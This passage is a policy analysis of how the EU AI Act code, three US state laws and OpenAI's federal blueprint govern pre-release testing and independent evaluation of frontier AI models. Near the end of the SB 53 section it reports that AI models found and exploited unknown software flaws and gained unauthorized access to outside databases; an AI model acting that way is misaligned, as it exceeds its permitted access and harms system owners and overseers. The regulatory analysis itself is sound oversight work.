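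The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. An older model can therefore serve as the standard of safety without having gone through the assessment, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It is unclear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation has "completed" the full assessment and can become the reference for the next one. If it can, five successive models, each two points better than the one before, would end up ten points above the last model that an outsider had tested.

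This exception probably exempts few flagship models, since a new flagship usually scores higher than all of the company's earlier models. It is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions, where a full outside evaluation would often add little.

The other exception applies when a company fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Anyone can verify that a call appeared and how long it stayed open, but the code sets no date for "early". The evaluator must have "significant domain expertise", and a company can say that a rejected applicant's expertise was not significant enough. The code sets no minimum fee, so a company could also offer terms that nobody would accept.

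A company that uses this exception may still release its model. It must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. It must also justify the exception in its report to the AI Office, so officials would at least know that no outsider had tested the model and could ask who had applied to do so.

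Searching for evaluators through a call of 20 business days and then testing for 20 more takes about eight weeks. A company still training its model two months before release would have to give evaluators an unfinished version, and testing that version can miss most of the model's ability, as METR found with GPT-4. Companies could avoid much of the delay by keeping evaluators under contract between releases. A rule could require this, and companies would then seldom need the second exception.

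### Companies that signed and companies that did not

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organizations that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list either.

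The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. A company that signs the code still has to follow it, and one that does can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty.

A company that did not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55 and must demonstrate compliance through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". It has to show that its own testing satisfies the Act, without an agreed document to point to. This may not leave it much freedom. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the voluntary code is already the standard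 for everyone, and a company gains little by refusing to sign except the right to argue over each point.

### Changing the method without changing the Act

To amend the AI Act, the Commission must propose a change and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. The Act therefore leaves details to instruments that are easier to change, each with a different author.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How long it takes | What it can change |
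|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints, with comments from companies and others | Nine months for the 2025 code | How companies can show that they comply with Article 55 |
| Harmonized technical standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Several years in the case of high-risk AI systems | The specification that a company can follow to gain a presumption of compliance |
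| Delegated act | The Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or the member states | Drafting, then normally three to six months for objections | The compute threshold and the criteria for systemic risk |
| Guidance | The Commission and its AI Office | No fixed period | How officials read the existing words |

The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission could raise the threshold by delegated act without amending the rest of the law. It could not use the same power to prescribe how a tester should prompt a model.

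The code is the quicker of the two main instruments for setting test methods, although nine months is still a long time in AI development. The chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. For very rare cases, they also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately. A regular schedule lets companies plan, while the emergency procedure would help if, for example, researchers found an inexpensive technique that revealed dangerous abilities in models that had already passed their tests.

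Harmonized standards are slower. The AI Act relies on them for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that covers uses such as medical devices and machinery. Companies were supposed to meet the requirements for these systems from August 2026, but key standards were not available and companies did not know how to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU responded by postponing the requirements.

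### Whether a written method goes stale or gets captured

Many critics of prescribed methods fear that the methods will remain in force after the science has moved on. The dates above support this fear, because a process that takes nine months cannot keep a test current if the test goes out of date in six. Companies may also build their testing around the prescribed method and then resist changes that would make them rebuild it. Once a company can prove compliance by following the document, it has less reason to look for dangers that the document does not mention.

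A related worry is capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Developers know the most about testing, so any drafter needs their help. Some of their influence is built into the code, because its definition of best practice depends on what the companies accept. The signatories also formed a taskforce to promote consistent application of the code, although the AI Office chairs it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the "KPIs", or performance indicators, and strengthened the reporting requirements instead. This is weak evidence of capture, because companies may have lobbied against measurable targets, but the drafters may also have honestly concluded that the targets would soon be obsolete.

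Defenders of prescribed methods reply that nobody can enforce an open duty until someone specifies how to meet it. The high-risk rules had no settled method and were postponed, which supports this view. Article 55 took effect on time, probably in part because the code had been finished three weeks earlier. To fine a company for elicitation below the state of the art, the AI Office would have to establish what the state of the art was, then defend that finding in court against a company with more money and often better-informed experts. It may prefer to fine companies for missing documents, which is much easier to prove.

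An open duty does not prevent capture either. If the law leaves the method to the company, the company chooses it and officials can only object afterward. A public drafting process at least lets outsiders see and contest the choices.

The objection is therefore strongest against fixed prompts, fixed benchmarks and maximum budgets, which become less informative as models improve. It has little force against a minimum of 20 business days or a duty to provide the version with the fewest safeguards. A minimum can become too low, but it does not stop anyone from doing more. Some companies would no doubt do only the minimum, but they would still give testers more time than a company that allowed a week.

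The code's security rules offer a compromise. They name specific measures, such as encrypting a model's parameters in transit and at rest with at least 256-bit security. A company may use an alternative if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies the choice in its report. Most companies can follow the list, and inspectors need to use judgment only when a company departs from it. Drafters could do the same for testing by publishing a default protocol for each major risk and letting companies substitute a better one. This would be harder for testing than for encryption, where experts largely agree on how to measure strength. To compare two elicitation methods, an inspector would probably have to run both on the same model and see which drew out more of its capabilities.

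Such defaults would also be cheaper than they first appear. If ten developers each released three models a year, a protocol that lasted two years would apply to 60 models, and the $10 million protocol in the earlier example would need only ten to pay for itself. The difficulty is keeping the protocol current for two years, which depends on whether the AI Office has people who notice when a method stops working.

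### Enforcement and revision by late 2026

In September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* stated, without citing a document, that Brussels had agreed to "thin out" requirements of this kind. That same month, however, Constantin (2026) wrote in the same outlet's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the summer's simplification had left the systemic-risk rules unchanged.

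The official record supports Constantin. The simplification was the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says it did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. The National Law Review says the systemic-risk obligations continue as planned. A week after the Omnibus took effect, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said that those obligations applied and that the AI Office had the power to enforce them. The claim about thinning out is fair for the high-risk rules but wrong for the duty to test frontier models.

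The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in one respect. When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and an AI system built on it, the office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising the system, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. So the office can examine a chatbot and the model behind it together, instead of sharing the work with national authorities.

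On August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. Those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. These requests are the only formal enforcement step known so far under the rules for general-purpose models. Shortly before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to start with priority issues such as safety and security. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

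Staffing may explain some of the caution. The chairs of the safety chapter had endorsed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the safety team had 38 people and the office had 145. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because judging whether a test was good enough takes far more expertise than checking whether a report arrived on time.

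The Commission's page for the code still lists only the text of July 2025, so changes have come through interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on October 28, 2026, covers one of the code's ten safety commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyzes the commitment's wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns part of it into a detailed checklist. The same approach could make the provisions on outside evaluators more definite, for example by stating how early the search for an evaluator must begin. It would help less with elicitation, because a checklist could record what the testers tried but not whether a better method would have found more.

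## California, New York and Illinois let developers choose the tests

The EU requires companies to evaluate their models, and its code describes how. The three US states that regulate frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois, require less. Their largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess severe risks and decide on releases. None of the three laws specifies a test, a method or a score that a model must reach.

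Coglianese and Lazer would call this management-based regulation. It resembles the hazard-plan rules for American meat processors, but meat inspectors can take their own samples, whereas none of the three laws gives a state agency the power to test a model.

California's law, SB 53, grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 bill in which State Senator Scott Wiener proposed a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it covered every large model regardless of risk, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A month later Wiener expanded SB 53, then a smaller bill, to put the recommendations into law, as he announced in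 *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) put the same thresholds into the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly adopted them in its *Artificial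 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The 2026 amendment switched to California's revenue threshold for deciding which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

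Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers have to publish a short report on each new frontier model, with facts such as its release date and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to cover dangerous-capability tests.

Inspectors can check compute and revenue, but the thresholds leave out some capable models. By Kaplan's figures, they miss most of the 2026 Claude models, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gave the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below the threshold. They did so even though the US Commerce Department's evaluator of frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

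Companies with large investments but few sales also escape the main duties. A startup that has raised $5 billion and earned nothing is not a large frontier developer, whatever models it has trained. Anthropic (2026) proposed a wider definition in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommendations to governments published in June. The definition would start at 10^25 operations and cover companies that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that too broad a definition puts unnecessary regulation on relatively harmless models.

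California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favor a numerical threshold, such as one for compute, over a capability threshold. The legislature would have to enact any change.

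The laws also limit which dangers a framework has to address. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, that last phrase excludes attacks in which a model helps a human hacker step by step. A developer could leave them out of its cyber tests and still have a complete framework.

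### What developers must publish, and when

A framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from internal use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

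The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information counts as the report. The report is due before or at release, so the developer doesn't have to show outsiders the results before the public has the model. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

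| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
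| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

These duties are mostly rules. Anyone can see whether a framework is on the company's website and whether a report appeared by the release date. The laws are vague about the tests. They set no minimum content for the summary of an assessment, so a developer could write only that it had assessed biological risk under its framework and found it acceptable, and argue that this was a summary. A summary that followed the STREAM checklist would contain far more. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which makes it easier to compare developers, but it does not require developers to report comparable information.

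### A duty to keep one's own promises

All three states can penalize a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so how definite the duty is depends on how specific the developer makes its framework. A developer that promises 300 attempts at each hacking task, with 50 million tokens per attempt, breaks the law if it stops after 250. One that promises only to "test rigorously with appropriate tools" could stop after ten attempts and still argue that it had complied.

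The laws therefore give companies a reason to promise little and word it loosely. Some already did this before the laws existed, such as the developer that wrote only that it would "seek to equip" its model with suitable tools. New York's requirement for detail discourages vague promises, although officials will have to judge how much detail is enough. Customers and investors may also prefer a company with firm commitments, but a company can satisfy them with a promise it knows it can easily keep.

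A developer may also lower its own requirements. It has 30 days to publish a change, so on a literal reading it could cut the required number of attempts, release a model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later. The laws' ban on misleading statements might cover this, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A duty to publish every change before the next release would close the gap, and an inspector could check compliance just by comparing two dates.

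The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine for it is hundreds of times that amount. New York's lawmakers originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Companies may well fear the publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit more than the fine.

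Before suing, the attorney general has to find out that a company skipped a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Employees are the most likely source of information, and SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation. This helps when an employee knows that the company broke a promise and is willing to report it, but much less when staff followed a framework that required too little.

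### The clause on outside evaluation

In a report passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, California's experts had warned that transparency alone was "insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary, citing the tobacco companies that had distorted public understanding of the evidence. Lawmakers added a clause on outside evaluation to SB 53 but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

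New York's lawmakers also dropped such a clause from RAISE. The version they passed in June 2025 was still stricter than California's law in another way: it would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amendment then replaced much of the text with California's. Neither state adopted the outside audits that advocates had wanted, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

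In California and New York, only a duty to disclose the use of outside assessors remains. A company must describe its approach to using them in its framework and state in its transparency report how far they were involved. A company that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

Illinois kept the clause in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no counterpart in California or New York. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before it passed in May, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. They may have supported it partly because the audit covers so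 little.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor therefore checks whether the company followed its framework and published what the law requires, but does not have to test the model.

A company might promise in its framework to give the model fifty faulty laboratory procedures and three attempts at finding the error in each. An auditor would confirm from the logs that the company ran 150 attempts. If the model would have succeeded on the tenth attempt at a procedure, the audit would not reveal it, because the company never promised a tenth attempt. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the act describes these as improvements to how the company ensures compliance, so advice to test harder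 would go beyond what the act covers.

The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Auditors already do this kind of work in other industries. The words "substantially" and "material" leave room for judgment, but two auditors would probably disagree less about whether a company ran the tests it promised than about whether those tests were good enough.

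An auditor could go further, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking compliance with the whole section therefore includes considering whether the company's public claims about its models are true. If a developer states that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence, and perhaps for permission to test the model. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which an auditor can assess without running tests. Another part of the act, on equivalent federal laws, refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which also suggests a broader role for auditors. No audit has taken place yet, so it is unclear how broadly the act will be read.

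Even the narrow reading improves on California's law, under which outsiders are unlikely to learn that a company skipped a test it had promised. But the audit is annual and does not have to precede a release, so a company that releases a new model every two months could release six between audits.

### How independent the auditor would be

In Illinois, the developer chooses its own auditor without needing any agency's approval. The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with employing or contracting people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial accounts but barely exist yet for frontier AI.

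The developer also pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. These conditions exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer or would earn a bonus for a clean report, and an inspector can verify both conditions from contracts and ownership records. But the auditor can still hope to be hired again. An auditor that is paid $2 million a year and expects to keep the work for five years has another $8 million at stake when it writes its first report. Illinois does not limit how many years in a row a developer may use the same auditor or what share of an auditor's income may come from one developer, though either limit could reduce this incentive.

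The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding that the company disputes. The act sets no minimum time for the audit, whereas the EU code gives 20 business days as an example for evaluations.

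The act gives the auditor no right to publish anything. The company publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it, after making its own redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report. The company must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

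The auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts. A disclosed conflict does not disqualify anyone. The act sets no waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

Such moves are common because few people know this work. The contributor list in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, shows three examples. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the developers' filings, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A third writer works at Transluce, which evaluates models. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but a strict rule against past ties would disqualify a good part of this small field.

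Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". MultiState notes that the audit requirement starts in 2028, which gives evaluators about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the necessary expertise. Unlike the EU code, Illinois makes no exception for companies that search for an evaluator and find none. Companies therefore can't use a half-hearted search as an excuse, but scarce auditors could charge a great deal, or companies will settle for auditors who know little about AI.

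### Remedies that a law could borrow

Anthropic's framework calls for more than Illinois requires. At least one independent evaluator would regularly examine a developer's models and safeguards and assess the risks itself. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would generally be free to publish anything else that wasn't confidential, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

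As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate developers, but several of these proposals would make its own work harder. They also address the weak points of the Illinois audit fairly directly. Some would be much easier to write as rules than others.

Pooled funding is among the easiest changes to make. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators, so no evaluator would depend on the goodwill of the company it was judging. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering their laws, and lawmakers could add the evaluators' fees to that charge. Each developer's contribution could depend on its revenue. Someone would still have to decide how much to pay for each evaluation, since a fixed price would favor evaluators who did the least work.

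Random assignment is a clear example of a rule, because anyone can check that a draw took place and that the company accepted the result. It is a remedy for what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator who will ask the least of them. Suppose four evaluators qualify and one is lenient. A developer with a free choice can hire the lenient one every year. Under a random draw, it would get that evaluator one year in four on average, and the chance of getting it three years in a row would be 1 in 64. The difficulty is finding enough evaluators for the draw. If the law excluded every evaluator with a current contract at the company, a developer that works with many evaluators might have none left to draw from.

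Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign only the highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Its example of a rating criterion, "rigor of public reasoning", is a legal standard. An official who fears catastrophe and one who does not would probably rate the same reassuring review differently. An agency could instead use measurable criteria, such as how often an evaluator missed a capability that someone later found, but it might have to wait years for enough cases.

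Under licensing, a rule requires developers to use a licensed evaluator, but the agency must use judgment to decide who gets a license. Licensing is still useful because the agency judges each evaluator once instead of judging each evaluation. The agency could also attach definite conditions to a license. Anthropic suggests several, including disclosure of funding, shareholdings and board seats. A "cooling-off period" before someone can move between a developer and an evaluator is also a definite condition. But because the field is so small, the loss of expertise from a two-year period might outweigh the gain in independence.

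Access and publication rights can mostly be fixed in rules too. A law could list the documents and model versions the evaluator must receive, set a minimum number of days for the review, and forbid the developer from blocking or editing it except to remove specified kinds of information. What counts as "reasonable responses" to questions or "sufficient time and/or access" would remain a matter of judgment. Anthropic would treat a lack of sufficient time or access as a violation on which an agency could act.

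Anthropic also wants governments to build the capacity to evaluate models themselves, which could one day replace private evaluators. OpenAI has proposed a government test too. Until governments can evaluate models, the quality of outside evaluation depends largely on what the companies allow.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies did much more than the law required in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

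In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organization to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement allows a deeper review because someone with an employee's access can follow up an unexpected lead, such as why a team dropped a test halfway through. An assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first. OpenAI's arrangement is broader. Four organizations are more likely to notice different things, and a company can less easily dismiss a criticism that several of them share. Delaying publication of a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor finds a serious problem a week before a release and agrees to wait a month, the public learns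 of it three weeks after the model is out.

Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than the Illinois act does, since they can publish in their own name and Anthropic has expressly given up its veto. But both are voluntary. The developers invited these evaluators and could decline to renew the invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner. METR takes part in both arrangements, which should help it compare the two companies, but much of the outside scrutiny of frontier AI now depends on one nonprofit.

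State law could make such arrangements harder to withdraw without requiring them. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published framework, so if Anthropic wrote METR's access and freedom from veto into its framework, it could be penalized for withdrawing them. Anthropic could still revise the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons. Few companies will volunteer for this if the law lets their competitors promise nothing, which is a reason to put the basic terms in the law itself.

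### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied only since January 2026, so there is little evidence about its effects. California's first official report on critical safety incidents is not due until January 1, 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policies. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting too long leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it.

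The year also showed that the risks were real. Singer and colleagues note that models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They consider SB 53 "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. They think the state still has to settle questions such as how detailed a framework must be. New York and Illinois copied much of the law, which is evidence that their legislatures liked the approach but doesn't show that it made any model safer.

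The main argument for letting developers choose the tests is that the technology changes quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The growth of token budgets in AISI's hacking tests supports this argument, since any budget fixed in SB 53 would soon have been too small. Companies also have most of the technical expertise, and a state emergency office is poorly qualified to tell them how to elicit a model's capabilities. If each developer uses its own methods, outsiders may also learn which ones work, whereas the blind spots of a single required protocol would stay hidden.

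That last advantage exists only if developers disclose how they tested, but SB 53 as written lets them report a finding with hardly any description of the method. The argument for flexible methods is a good reason to let developers choose their tests, though it does little to justify accepting vague descriptions of them.

New York is best placed to require more disclosure. Its law authorizes the new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could probably require developers to state their token budgets, the number of attempts and the tools they gave the model without new legislation, though developers would still choose their own tests. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The only regulations it mentions for that office concern federal rules that can substitute for the state's incident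 reporting.

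## OpenAI's proposal for a government test with a deadline and no veto

No federal law in the United States requires developers to let the government test a model before release, but the largest developers already allow it. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements continue on updated terms.

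In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making such tests compulsory. CAISI could not block a release and would have to finish each test by a deadline. If CAISI was late, the developer could release its model anyway.

### What developers already do voluntarily

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST mentions neither a review period nor a duty to wait for the results.

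President Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on June 2 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns only models' cyberattack and cyberdefense capabilities. Agencies are to develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

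Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example. It was a compromise between an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry, who wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration settled the details in August but had not published them a month later. People who had attended the briefings told reporters some of the contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. Testing this late avoids the problem METR found when it tested an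 unfinished GPT-4, but leaves a developer little time to fix anything.

### The blueprint, clause by clause

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it calls a blueprint for a federal framework, on the same day as the executive order. The table shows what the blueprint's main testing clauses specify and what Congress would still have to decide.

| Clause | Left for Congress to decide |
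|---|---|
| CAISI evaluates the most capable models before public release | Which models these are, and which later versions need a new test |
| The duty starts once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity | Who declares that CAISI is ready |
| CAISI recommends safeguards but cannot approve or block a release | Whether a developer must answer each recommendation |
| The developer publishes the findings and its response | How much detail to publish, and what to do about classified findings |
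| CAISI must finish within a period set by law | How long the period is, and when it starts |
| If CAISI is late, the developer may release without penalty | Whether CAISI completes the test afterward |

The evaluation would cover the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Developers could still share the model with private evaluators before or during CAISI's review.

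If the government does the testing, no inspector has to judge whether a developer tried hard enough when it tested its own model. Under the blueprint, the developer only has to hand over the model and wait. CAISI chooses the method and can change it for the next model without amending the law, although it would still need help from the developer's staff.

Most of the blueprint's gaps can be filled with numbers or dates, but the condition for starting depends on an official's judgment that CAISI is ready. An official who thinks the science of testing is immature might never consider CAISI ready, while a worried one might consider it ready now. Congress could replace the condition with a date or a count, such as 20 evaluations completed on time within a year.

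Another clause could undermine the promise of release "without penalty". OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation". If CAISI missed its deadline, a developer could sell the model to the public but perhaps not to the government. This problem would not arise if a private evaluation also counted as recognized.

In September OpenAI asked Congress to act before adjourning. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. The rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. Lehane referred to the blueprint but did not repeat its terms on the deadline and the veto. He also wrote that OpenAI would support serious bills "even when they are not exactly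 what we would have designed", so the company might accept a different rule for missed deadlines.

### Khan's critique

Two weeks after the blueprint appeared, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). It argues that the blueprint's duties form a sequence, though they read as a list, and that the most important ones depend on things that do not exist yet.

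Test methods are the main example. According to Khan, researchers have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, or even the risks from cyberattacks and weapons. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation and whistleblowers depend on the term. Definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

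The lack of agreed testing methods is a bigger problem for a law that prescribes a method than for one that tells CAISI to test. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without waiting for agreement. Failing to define which models and risks the duty covers would be a more serious problem than lacking agreed methods, because a developer has to know whether it must submit a model.

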